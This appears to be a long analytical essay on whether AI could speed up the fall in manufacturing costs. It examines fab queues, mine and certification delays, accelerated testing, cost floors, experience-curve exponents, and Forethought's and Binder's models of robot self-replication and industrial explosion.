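Urgency mostly leads companies to build more plants at once, which adds to cumulative output faster but doesn't finish any one plant sooner. In the chip shortage that began in 2020, companies first got more out of their existing fabs. *Increasing Chip Production* (2022), from the American chip industry's trade association, SIA, reports that fabs ran above 95% of capacity, when the industry counts 80% as full. In the current AI boom, the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC is doubling its pace of expansion, and five fabs for its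 2-nanometre chips are due to start up in one year, according to TechNode's *TSMC accelerates 2nm expansion as AI demand surges* (2026).

Mines take much longer. Manalo's *From Discovery to Delay* (2026) found an average of 16 years from discovery to production across 232 mining projects. The 203 mines already operating averaged 14 years, and the 29 still waiting to open will average nearly 30. For copper alone, S&P Global (2026) gives an average of 17.5 years. Manalo's study covers only mines discovered since 1990, so any that opened in the 1990s must have taken less than ten years. This makes its description of the 30-year figure as five times the lead time of the 1990s misleading.

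Much of the delay comes from human decisions. Manalo names permits as the main cause of current delays. S&P Global (2025) expects the Tampakan copper and gold project in the Philippines to take 36 years, including 12 under a ban on open-pit mining. Governments could shorten such delays without new technology, though local communities often have serious reasons to object.

### Waiting inside the factory

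A chip also spends months in the fab. Semiconductor Engineering's *Battling Fab Cycle Times*, written before 7-nanometre chips reached production, gives a rule of thumb of 1 to 1.5 days per patterned layer, or about 40 days for a 28-nanometre chip and an expected 80 to 85 for a 7-nanometre one. TSMC now needs four to six months for fabrication and packaging together, according to Culpium's *TSMC's N2 Node is Almost Booked Out for the Next Two Years*. *From Latency to Reaction* (2025), by the industry association SEMI, estimates that fab cycle times have grown by 14.8% a year since 2020, a rate that doubles them in five years.

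These times slow learning as well as delivery. If engineers have to see finished wafers before deciding what to try next, an 80-day cycle allows between four and five rounds of experiments a year.

Wafers spend most of their time in a fab waiting. Rahman, McCreadie and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Multi-Criteria Bottleneck Severity Index (DMBSI) for Semiconductor Wafer Manufacturing*, followed 22 batches of wafers through a fab owned by the disk-drive maker Seagate. The batches took 23.4 days on average, but machines were processing them for only 20.2% of that time, or less than five days. Seven of the 57 kinds of step took up about 55% of the total time. Halving the wait at the worst bottleneck would cut the total by only 7.2%, and improving the five worst would cut it by about 19%.

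Fabs have long queues partly because they keep expensive machines busy. In a standard approximation, waiting time is proportional to u/(1 − u), where u is the share of time a machine is in use. That factor is 19 at 95% use and 4 at 80%, so a fab that went from 95% to 80% would cut waiting time by about four-fifths, but it would make 16% fewer wafers with the same equipment. McKinsey's *Semiconductors etching the new map of strategic supply* attributes roughly 35% of a fab's lifetime production cost to equipment and 10–15% to construction. Spreading those costs over fewer wafers would make each one cost 8–9% more. Rahman and colleagues warn that the approximation's assumptions often fail in fabs, so these numbers are rough.

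Fudzilla (2025) cites a JPMorgan estimate that customers pay up to twice the normal price for rush orders that skip the queue, and that these orders make up about 10% of TSMC's production. A fab could learn faster by giving its experimental wafers the same priority, but it can't prioritize every wafer. AI scheduling might shorten the queues for all of them, and judging by the Seagate figures, there seems to be plenty of waiting to remove.

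### Tests that take years

Engineers can speed up some durability tests by making conditions harsher. Even unused batteries lose capacity through chemical reactions, which run faster when the cells are hot. A company can therefore store cells at high temperatures for a few months and calculate how long they would last in a cool room. This calculation usually relies on the Arrhenius law, which relates reaction speed to temperature.

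Lam, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *A decade of insights*, checked the method against 232 commercial cells stored for up to 13 years. For one type of Panasonic cell, the results at 45°C and 60°C implied that cells kept at 24°C would fall to 90% of their original capacity after 128 weeks. They lasted 231 weeks. Underestimating cell life is the safer error, but it could have led a company to reject a good design.

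Harsher tests can also cause failures that ordinary use would not. *Battery Second Life* (2026), a review of experiments on reused batteries, found that capacity mostly took a sudden downward turn when researchers combined three or more stresses, such as heat and fast charging. ZSW's *Accelerated ageing of photovoltaic modules* describes the 1,000-hour test that solar panels undergo at 85°C and 85% humidity. The test takes only six weeks, but the international standard for panels, IEC's *Terrestrial photovoltaic (PV) modules* (2021), states that its test results are not "a quantitative prediction of module lifetime". Manufacturers can sell a new panel quickly because buyers accept some uncertainty about how long it will last.

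AI could make better predictions from short tests, as in the battery-charging experiment, but a new battery chemistry has no full-life records to learn from. Testing more cells at once doesn't produce the records any sooner. *Characterization, ageing and post-mortem dataset of commercial 58Ah prismatic NMC cells* (2026) describes ageing tests on 41 cells in four climate chambers, which allowed comparisons across many conditions but still required monitoring the cells for about a year.

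Hot metal under load slowly stretches, which engineers call creep. For metals used in nuclear reactors, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers allows creep tests to be extrapolated only threefold in time. Approving an alloy for 100,000 hours of service, or 11.4 years, therefore requires about 3.75 years of tests, according to Hogan's *Commercial Alloy Qualified for New Use, Expanding Nuclear Operating Temperature*. Idaho National Laboratory, which led the work on Alloy 617, has 21 machines for such tests. Doubling that number would let the lab test more samples at once but wouldn't shorten each test.

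The whole project took 12 years, including three years of votes in committees that meet four times a year. The committees could meet more often, but nobody can finish a 33,000-hour test in 3,000 hours. Engineers don't have to wait for all the data, though. *Draft Fatigue Design Curves and Creep-Fatigue Interaction Diagram* describes a plan to approve another alloy, 709, for 100,000 hours of service, then 300,000, then 500,000. Under the threefold rule, the last stage would need 19 years of tests, but reactor designers could start using the alloy after the first stage.

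Aircraft certification has a similar mix of testing and paperwork. A new type takes five to nine years and an amended type three to five, according to the FAA's *Airworthiness Certification*. The Boeing 737 MAX, an amended type, took from January 2012 to March 2017. In 1965, the Douglas DC-9 took 205 days from its first flight, according to Lynceans' *How Long Does it Take to Certify a Commercial Airliner?*. The FAA counts from the application, so the figures are not directly comparable. A quicker review is also not necessarily better, since two 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019.

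### How much time faster thinking can save

Say one round of development takes ten weeks, of which engineers spend three planning and seven making and testing things. If AI did the planning ten times faster, the round would take 7.3 weeks. If it planned instantly, the round would take seven weeks, which is only 1.4 times as fast as before. In general,

speed-up = 1 / (p + (1 − p)/s)

where p is the physical share of the work and s is how many times faster the thinking gets. However large s becomes, the speed-up can't exceed 1/p. That limit is 1.4 when physical work takes 70% of the time, 1.1 when it takes 90% and 5 when it takes 20%.

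A project can beat this limit by needing fewer rounds. Ten rounds in sequence take 100 weeks, or 70 with instant planning. If the ten trials are independent, as in Muth's random search, the company can run them all at once and finish in seven weeks. But engineers usually want to see one result before they choose the next trial.

At the opposite extreme, every trial improves on the best method so far and halves the cost on average. Ten trials in a row then divide the average cost by 1,024, while the best of m trials run side by side divides it by only m + 1. No real product improves that much in ten trials, but the example shows how many extra trials it takes to save a round. Each row of the table reaches the same average cost.

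| Trials per round | Rounds | Total trials | Weeks, with instant planning | Speed-up over 100 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 70 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 5 | 15 | 35 | 2.9 |
| 31 | 2 | 62 | 14 | 7.1 |
| 1,023 | 1 | 1,023 | 7 | 14.3 |

Halving the number of rounds requires only five extra trials. Going from two rounds to one requires almost a thousand more and saves seven weeks. AI helps because planning 31 good trials is a lot of work for people, but the company still needs the equipment to run them. If the seven-week test were a 3.75-year creep test, even the single round in the last row would take 3.75 years.

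### Why mature products run into a floor

The opening section described a $100 product with a $40 floor and the other $60 on a 20% experience curve. The floor starts at 40% of the cost, but it makes up 57% after three doublings of cumulative output and 86% after ten. Each doubling cuts the cost above the floor by 20%, which lowers total cost by 12% at the start, 9% after three doublings and 3% after ten. Judged by total cost alone, the factory would seem to have almost stopped learning, even though each doubling still removed a fifth of the cost above the floor.

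Chemistry sets a minimum amount of lithium for a battery, which puts a floor under part of its cost. Each lithium atom in a cell can deliver one electron per discharge. At the 3.2 volts of a lithium iron phosphate cell, storing one kilowatt-hour takes at least 81 grams of lithium, or about 0.43 kilograms of lithium carbonate, the form companies often buy. At $10 a kilogram, the carbonate costs $4.30. That would have been about half a percent of the $810 that a kilowatt-hour of laptop cells cost in the late 1990s, but it is 9% of the cost of cells at $50 per kilowatt-hour. The cell also needs other materials, including graphite, copper and aluminium. If scarcity raises the price of lithium carbonate to $50 a kilogram, the minimum lithium cost becomes $21.50 per kilowatt-hour, and new mines may take many years to bring it down again.

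Chip plants have a different mix of costs. In McKinsey's base case, materials account for 25% of the cost, equipment for about 35%, and utilities and construction for 10–15% each. That leaves 10–20% for labour and maintenance, so eliminating both costs would save no more than that. AI could save more by getting more good chips from each wafer and more wafers from each machine.

These shares are not a permanent floor, because AI might also lower costs for equipment makers and chemical suppliers, which have engineers and factories of their own. Further up the supply chain, more of the cost comes from energy, ore and the use of machines, and these costs are harder to reduce with AI.

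Redesigning a product can lower its cost floor. Solar panels are priced by the watt, but much of the glass and framing they need depends on their area. A panel that turns 29% of sunlight into electricity instead of 23% needs 21% less glass per watt. About 29% is the theoretical limit for an ordinary silicon cell, but adding a layer of a second material that absorbs different colours of light raises the limit above 40%. Similarly, sodium-ion batteries avoid the cost of lithium, although they store less energy per kilogram and so need more of some other materials.

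AI could help a lot here, since finding such a material is partly a search problem. But a new material also brings back the delays. Perovskites, the leading candidates for the second layer in solar cells, tend to break down in heat and moisture, and a six-week test can't show whether a panel made with them will last 25 years.

### When costs rise with experience

Some products get more expensive as companies build more of them. The energy researcher Nebojsa Nakicenovic gives nuclear reactors in the United States and France as examples in *Uses and Abuses of Learning, Experience, and Knowledge Curves*, the National Academies' record of a workshop. Another speaker, Edward Rubin, found that pollution controls for coal power plants often got more expensive over the first few projects before their costs began to fall.

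A common explanation for the rising cost of American reactors is that safety rules changed during construction, especially after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, so builders had to redo finished work. Many utilities also ordered reactors, often to their own designs, so each builder had little repetition to learn from. Costs also rose in France, which had one state-owned utility and a few standard designs, so there were probably other causes too, such as larger and more complicated reactors that took longer to build.

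Delay raises costs by adding interest. If a utility borrows at 8% a year and spends evenly over five years of construction, interest adds about 22% to the cost of the plant. If the same work takes ten years, interest adds about 51%, so the plant costs almost a quarter more even if it uses the same concrete and steel.

The builders may have been learning even as costs rose. Nordhaus's h, the rate at which costs fall for reasons other than learning, may have been negative. Suppose cumulative reactor output grows by 15% a year and the true experience exponent is 0.15, so learning cuts costs by about 2.3% a year. If stricter rules and more complicated designs add 5% a year, costs rise by about 2.7% a year. An experience curve fitted to these figures would show costs rising by 14% with every doubling of cumulative output, even though learning was lowering them.

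AI could help with some of these causes. It could check a design against the rules before construction starts, or plan the work so that crews spend less time waiting. It could do much less about rules that change during construction. Some of the extra cost paid for safer reactors, and a cheaper design would have to be just as safe.

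## How fast AI could lower costs under each reading of the evidence

In the boldest forecasts, AI speeds up physical work as well as cognitive work. AI systems would control robots that build more robots and factories, so cumulative output would double much faster than it can when companies must find workers for every new plant. Most of the speedup in these forecasts comes from this faster construction. How much cheaper products would get and whether growth would keep accelerating depend on the experience exponent, and the studies' estimates of it differ.

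### Robots that build robots

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) is a research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, who call it rough and say they are less confident than usual in its methods. They expect AI systems to start by directing human workers, which they think could raise physical output about tenfold. Robots would then replace the workers, and eventually very small machines would replace the robots.

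Forethought estimates in two ways how quickly robots could double their own number, assuming today's physical technology and plenty of AI to control it. One compares the value factories produce with what the factories cost. American manufacturers produced about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment (the note prints both figures in billions). If they had made nothing but more factories and machines, they would have doubled the stock in about two years. Forethought expects AI management to cut that time by a factor of two to four, to a year or less.

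The other way is to calculate how long a robot would take to pay for itself. A manual worker in the United States earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works day and night at twice the average worker's pace would do work worth $240,000 a year, so a $100,000 robot would pay for itself in five months. Building new factories in a hurry would lengthen this to between one and two years, and removing the cost of human thinking from the robot's price would shorten it to about one year. For comparison, the most recent doubling of the world's stock of robots took six years.

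Growth accelerates if robots get cheaper, because the same factories can then make more of them. When the cost halves, the growth rate doubles. Forethought says it has no trustworthy data for an experience curve for robots, so it borrows figures from other sectors. Halving costs takes one to ten doublings of production in chemicals, 1 to 2.5 in hardware, three in the whole economy and 0.2 in computer chips. Forethought concludes that robot production will probably have to double one to five times to halve the cost, which means a learning rate of 50% to 13%.

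Davidson and Hadshar then extend the curve over a billionfold increase in robots. They count fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots ever made, and calculate that 5% of the sunlight reaching the Earth could power 100 trillion. Even a cautious version of their curve shortens the doubling time to a few days over that range. As a check, they note that fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks.

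The note's figures for chemicals, hardware and energy come from Nagy and colleagues, whose data could not separate the effect of output from that of time. Its figures for the whole economy and for chips come from Bloom and colleagues, who measured accumulated research rather than units produced. Using research in place of production rests on an assumption, stated in a footnote, that robot research doubles whenever the number of robots does. The only figure for robots themselves, from the investment company ARK Invest, is that costs halve with each doubling of cumulative output, and it comes without raw data. By Sahal's identity, a robot industry whose cumulative output doubled every six years would show the same 50% learning rate if prices fell 11% a year for any reason.

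Studies that tried to isolate the effect of output mostly find slower experience curves. The wartime labour-hours exponent of 0.217 implies 4.6 doublings to halve cost, which is within Forethought's range. The battery estimates imply seven to nine doublings, the wartime contract prices imply nine, and the munitions costs imply eighteen.

Forethought reasonably replies that if AI systems did more research whenever production grew, an exponent that includes the effect of research would be the better guide. But the observed exponents also include progress that came with time. Costs that fall 5% a year for reasons unrelated to production fall by only 0.1% in a week, so this progress would add almost nothing to the cost reduction per doubling once robots doubled every week.

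### Would a superintelligence learn along a steeper curve?

When Hadshar and Davidson posted the note on the forum LessWrong in June 2025, one commenter argued that the slope of the experience curve should depend on intelligence. The commenter expected a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than any person, to need fewer doublings of cumulative production to halve a cost because it would learn faster and need fewer experiments.

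Davidson disagreed and guessed that a superintelligence would learn ten times as much from each experiment and each unit produced. That would bring a sudden gain when it took over from people, and costs would then follow the old curve. If human engineers could reach a one-month doubling time with 100 billion robots, a superintelligence would reach it with 10 billion.

The commenter answered with a thought experiment in which rich parents pay a group of mediocre ten-year-olds to manufacture robots, and asked whether the children would merely need to build ten times as many robots as Tesla to reach the same price. Davidson thought they would get stuck much earlier, perhaps without ever making a working robot. He suggested that human engineers might likewise reach a plateau, while a superintelligence continued to a higher one.

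Davidson objected to a steeper slope mainly because it requires an advantage that never stops growing. A superintelligence that started by learning ten times as much per unit as people do would eventually learn more than a thousand times as much. The commenter thought such ratios were quite normal, since modern engineers can build a working rope bridge at the first attempt, whereas ancient builders may have needed a thousand failures. Davidson conceded that people learned the scientific method through long trial and error, and that a superintelligence might discover something comparable. The advantage could then reach ten thousand to one, either in one enormous gain or in a series of gains that looked like a steeper curve.

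The two readings ended up fairly close. In the search models, repeated gains look like a steeper slope for as long as they continue. The leading AI systems' advantage over experts at choosing computational experiments has recently doubled about every three months. If that pace carried over to factories, the cost curve would be very steep until the AI systems stopped improving.

Neither of them discussed how much the gain depends on the exponent. With the usual exponent of 0.32, learning ten thousand times as much from every unit cuts cost by 95%. With the munitions exponent of 0.055, it cuts cost by 40%. If output has little effect on cost, learning more from each unit also has little effect. The commenter's own firewood example supports this. He supposed that the price of firewood stayed about the same for hundreds of thousands of years while people gathered vastly more of it, until machines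 took over the logging.

### What industry accounts imply

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, estimates how fast a robot economy could grow. Instead of an experience curve, Binder starts from the US government's input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. Steelmaking needs ore, electricity and machinery, for example, and making machinery needs steel and electronics. If robots did all the work and every industry's output went into making more capacity, the tables would determine the maximum rate at which the whole economy could grow. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to calculate this rate.

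Binder's series of posts, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, gives the details. The table shows the doubling time as each complication is added to the calculation. "Emergency" means staffing plants around the clock, as in wartime, with normal stops for maintenance, and "non-stop" means running them without any stops.

| Included in the calculation | Doubling time, emergency running | Doubling time, non-stop running |
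|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 10 months | 6 months |
| Cost of robots and computing | 11 months | 7 months |
| Dearer mining and energy | 12 months | 7 months |
| Delays in building and installing | 14 months | 9 months |
| People consuming part of the output | 26 months | 15 months |

These figures agree well with Forethought's one-year doubling and rest on much better data. They also suggest that its tenfold gain from AI-directed workers is too high. Judging by Binder's growth rates, running every machine in the country all 168 hours of the week would only about double the output of existing equipment, so a tenfold rise would need a great deal of new equipment as well as better workers.

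Binder's numbers also imply that even a rapid fall in robot costs would add little to growth. If robots and computing cost nothing, the growth rate under emergency running would rise by about 8%, from 0.79 to 0.85 a year. In the fastest-growing economy, robot manufacturing makes up 1.4% of output, compared with 19.5% for construction and 17.1% for machinery. The experience curves for buildings, machine tools and metals therefore matter more, because these would have to get cheaper for the economy to keep accelerating.

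Those industries are old, so their cumulative output takes a long time to double. An industry that has long grown by 3% a year has made about 33 times its current yearly output. Even if its output began to double every year, its cumulative output would take more than four years to double, so any learning from the boom would come late.

Historical tables are even less encouraging for Forethought's extrapolation. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* applies the free-labour calculation to American tables going back to 1947, and the maximum growth rate has more than halved since then. Over those seven decades, American industry replaced workers with machines, which raised output per worker but used more capital per unit of output. Labour-hours curves such as Wright's measure savings in labour, which would matter least when robots do the work. Engineers with cheap labour and scarce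 machines would presumably try to save capital instead, so the trend might well reverse. But nobody has measured how quickly capital per unit falls with experience when engineers are trying to reduce it.

Binder estimates that such an economy could double in four to eight months with existing or older methods. It would drop the offices and services that only people need, run all plants more like the best ones, build cheaper equipment that wears out sooner, and return to some labour-intensive techniques. Each of these changes is a one-time level shift.

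Today's economy can't start at that speed because it makes too many consumer goods and too few machines, as the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* explains. Binder expects electricity generation to take about four years to double, then two to double again. Prices of physical goods would rise at first, because investors would outbid everyone else for machinery and builders. Manufacturing would therefore probably get more expensive before it got cheaper.

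### Running the loop with different exponents

What the loop would do with the exponents from wartime orders and battery subsidies takes a separate calculation, which neither Forethought nor Binder has made. Suppose the growth rate of the robot stock Z is proportional to Z^b, because cheaper robots multiply faster, and the first doubling takes a year. Every doubling then takes 2^(−b) times as long as the one before. With a learning rate of 20%, the doublings take 1 year, 0.8, 0.64 and so on. Infinitely many of them fit into

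1 / (1 − 2^(−b)) years

which is one divided by the learning rate, or five years in this case. Nothing physical can grow without limit, so the result only marks the date by which something outside the formula must have stopped the growth.

| Source of the exponent | Learning rate | Years until there are 10,000 times as many robots | Years until the formula breaks down | Doubling time after a billionfold increase |
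|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought's figure for the whole economy | 21% | 4.6 | 5 | 9 hours |
| Wartime labour hours | 14% | 6.2 | 7 | 4 days |
| Car batteries, revised abstract | 9% | 7.9 | 11 | 20 days |
| Wartime contract prices | 7% | 8.8 | 14 | 40 days |
| Wartime munitions costs | 4% | 10.6 | 27 | 4 months |
| No learning, costs fall 5% a year | – | 10.2 | never | 5 months |
| No improvement of any kind | 0% | 13.3 | never | 1 year |

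The last column is extremely sensitive to the exponent, and Forethought's doubling times of days or weeks require an exponent at least as large as the one for contract prices or batteries. The third column is much less sensitive. Growing from 100,000 robots to a billion, a ten-thousandfold increase, takes 13 years even if nobody finds a cheaper way to make them. Self-replication accounts for most of the growth over that range, and learning shortens the 13 years by between a fifth and two-thirds.

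All these figures assume that the robots' owners reinvest everything. Davidson acknowledged in the LessWrong discussion that only about 20% of output goes into investment today, and that every doubling would take five times as long at that rate. If owners reinvested half, the times in the table would double, except in the row where costs fall 5% a year. Costs in that row fall with time rather than with the number of robots, so reaching 10,000 times as many robots would take about 17 years instead of 10.2.

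The table also leaves out cost floors and shortages. If 40% of the cost of new capacity were a floor, the doubling time could never drop below about five months. Another commenter pointed out that a solar panel takes one to four years to generate the energy used to make it, which limits how fast a solar-powered factory could copy itself. Others replied that some living plants double in days on sunlight, so the limit applies to current panels and might not last.

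Construction delays are harder to escape. Binder's third part shows this with a simple formula for an economy in which new capacity starts work only after a delay L:

growth rate = k × e^(−growth rate × L)

Here k is the growth rate without any delay. If k = 0.8, the economy doubles in about ten months without a delay and in 14 months with a delay of half a year. If new capacity became ten times cheaper, the half-year delay would lengthen the doubling time from one month to three and a half. If capacity became a hundred times cheaper, the delay would lengthen it from three days to 47. So with the delay, a hundredfold fall in cost makes growth only nine times faster, and the delay has to shrink before robots can double in a week.

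### Forecasts that disagree

Many people who expect rapid industrial growth disagree about the role of intelligence in it. In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu rejected the idea of an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves. Besiroglu compared the term to calling the Industrial Revolution a horsepower explosion. Both still expect the economy to double every year or two after automation. Daniel Kokotajlo, who expects AI systems to improve quickly, told the interviewer Rodriguez that robots and infrastructure would then become the main bottleneck.

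In the economic models that Trammell and Korinek (2023) reviewed in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, fully automating production, so that machines can copy themselves, raises the growth rate. Automating research, so that machines can also improve themselves, makes growth accelerate. The bottom row of the table above includes only the copying.

*The Limits to Explosive Growth*, from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, objects that explosive growth follows from a mathematical coincidence. It points out that growth models behave very differently depending on whether returns to adding inputs are slightly below, equal to or slightly above one. Below one, growth eventually slows down, and above one it accelerates towards infinity.

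That is true of the robot loop, where the exponent b determines whether the formula breaks down. If scarcer materials made each doubling of robots slightly more expensive, so that b was −0.055 instead of 0.055, the formula would never break down, but reaching 10,000 times as many robots would take 17 years instead of 10.6. The objection defeats forecasts of unlimited growth but is much weaker against a forecast of ten-thousandfold growth within two decades.

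The economists Jones and Tonetti make the stronger case for slow change. They forecast that automation will make output only 4% higher by 2040, and only 19% higher by 2060, than it would otherwise have been. They attribute this to what they call weak links, the tasks that people still do, which limit output however fast the machines become. Physical steps similarly limit how far faster thinking can speed up a project.

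Machines in American business have improved much faster than workers. Jones and Tonetti calculate that 87% of productivity growth up to 2023 would have been lost if the set of automated tasks had stayed as it was in 1950 while the machines kept improving. Most of the gain came from giving machines new tasks. By that reasoning, an experience curve for robots would do little to lower manufacturing costs unless robots keep taking over tasks that people still do.

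Jones and Tonetti's forecast depends on how fast automation will spread, and they got that figure from ChatGPT. They describe this as the weak link in their results and warn that the numbers will probably change. Binder's answer to the general argument is that if people still had to do one task in twenty, workers freed from the other nineteen could move to it, and production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of labour. Both can be right, because Jones and Tonetti forecast the decades in which automation spreads, while Binder calculates what happens when it is complete. Vasco Grilo, sharing a podcast interview with Binder (Moorhouse 2026, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*), commented that Binder's analysis shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is.

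### An ordinary product after five years

Most manufacturers will feel AI's effects long before robots build whole factories. If its cost kept falling at the old pace, the $100 product would cost $57 after five years. The table compares four ways AI might lower the cost further, under three explanations of the past decline. Any part of the decline that output did not cause is assumed to continue over time, regardless of output.

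| What AI changes | Output caused all of the past decline | Output caused half | Output caused none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $57 | $57 | $57 |
| Cumulative output doubles every year | $33 | $43 | $57 |
| Factories learn ten times as much from each new unit | $29 | $41 | $57 |
| Both of these | $16 | $30 | $57 |
| Ten times as much research | $43 | $43 | $43 |

Suppose the knowledge stock is worth ten years of research spending and has an exponent of 0.2, close to the estimate for wind farms by Klaassen and colleagues. Spending ten times as much for five years adds fifty years' worth of research at the usual rate, so the stock grows sixfold and cost falls by 30%. Five more years of ordinary spending would have raised the stock by half and cut cost by 8%, so the extra research leaves the product 24% cheaper than it would have been. If knowledge depreciates by 10% a year, the saving is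 27%.

The research row is the same in every column because it assumes an exponent of 0.2 regardless of what caused the rest of the decline. If research contributed nothing in the past, the cost stays at $57. If research has an exponent of 0.45, as Jamasb's estimate for onshore wind implies, the extra spending lowers the cost by about 46%, to $31. The calculation also assumes that ten times the spending produces ten times the useful research. AI systems could easily supply ten times the thinking, but laboratories would also have to run many more experiments.

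The middle column is the best supported, because the controls in the studies of munitions, contract prices and car batteries cut the exponents by nearly half. In that column, if AI let producers double output every year and learn ten times as much from each unit, the price would fall to $30 in five years instead of about eleven. But producers would have to make 31 units for every one that existed at the start, and find buyers for them. If the price could not fall below $40, the same changes would bring it to $58 after five years instead of $74.

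The outlook in the right column is poor only if AI does not affect outside progress. That progress comes from sources such as better materials and machines from other industries, and AI could speed up some of the work behind them. If AI doubled the yearly decline in cost, the product would cost $33 after five years even if no extra units were made. We can't tell from any of the econometric studies whether AI could do that.

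### Humanoid robots

Humanoid robots are an unusually favourable case for an experience curve, because companies have made so few of them. Binder reports that the Chinese company Unitree sells its child-sized G1 for about $13,500, and that Tesla is reportedly aiming for $20,000 for its full-sized Optimus. Full-sized robots now cost far more. Forethought put the production cost at $30,000 to $150,000 in 2025 and used $100,000 as a round figure, while Binder's series puts the current cost in the low hundreds of thousands.

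The table shows how many robots companies would have to make to lower each robot's cost from $100,000 to $20,000 through learning from output alone. It starts from Forethought's upper limit of 100,000 robots made so far.

| Learning rate | Total robots needed | Years, if the total doubles every year |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (ARK Invest) | 500,000 | 2 |
| 21% (Forethought's figure for the whole economy) | 12.5 million | 7 |
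| 14% (wartime labour hours) | 170 million | 11 |
| 9% (car batteries, revised abstract) | 10 billion | 17 |
| 7% (wartime contract prices) | 390 billion | 22 |

The starting figure is generous, since none of the robots it counts does factory work. About half are small sociable robots such as SoftBank's Pepper and Nao, and most of the rest are companion robots, some of which Forethought may have counted twice. If manufacturers learned anything useful from only 1,000 of the robots made so far, every total in the middle column would be a hundred times smaller. The early doublings would also be quick, because one modest factory could make enough robots for several in a year.

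However, most of the saving that brings the price down to $20,000 would probably come from larger factories and from suppliers' experience making other products, rather than from experience making humanoid robots. A humanoid robot uses motors, batteries, sensors and metal parts much like those in a car, and Binder expects it to cost tens of thousands of dollars when companies make as many humanoids as cars. Savings from these sources would also explain how Unitree can charge $13,500 for its G1 without having made millions of robots, although the G1 is small and its price may not cover its full cost.

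Robot prices have also fallen quickly from year to year. Forethought cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that robot costs had recently fallen by 40% a year. The bank had earlier forecast 15–20%. A $100,000 robot would fall to $20,000 in just over three years at 40% a year, compared with seven to ten years at 15–20%. A rate like 40% rarely lasts, particularly for a product whose makers have just begun to replace custom parts with standard ones.

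A robot's price can matter less to a manufacturer than whether the robot needs supervision. A $100,000 robot that ran around the clock for three years would cost about $3.80 an hour, leaving out electricity and repairs. A $20,000 robot would cost about 76 cents an hour. If the robots work as well as a person paid $30 an hour, the expensive one saves about $26 an hour and the cheaper one about $3 more. But if one person has to supervise every three robots, supervision adds $10 an hour per robot. AI control good enough to let the robots work unsupervised would then save over three times as much as the fall in price from $100,000 to $20,000.
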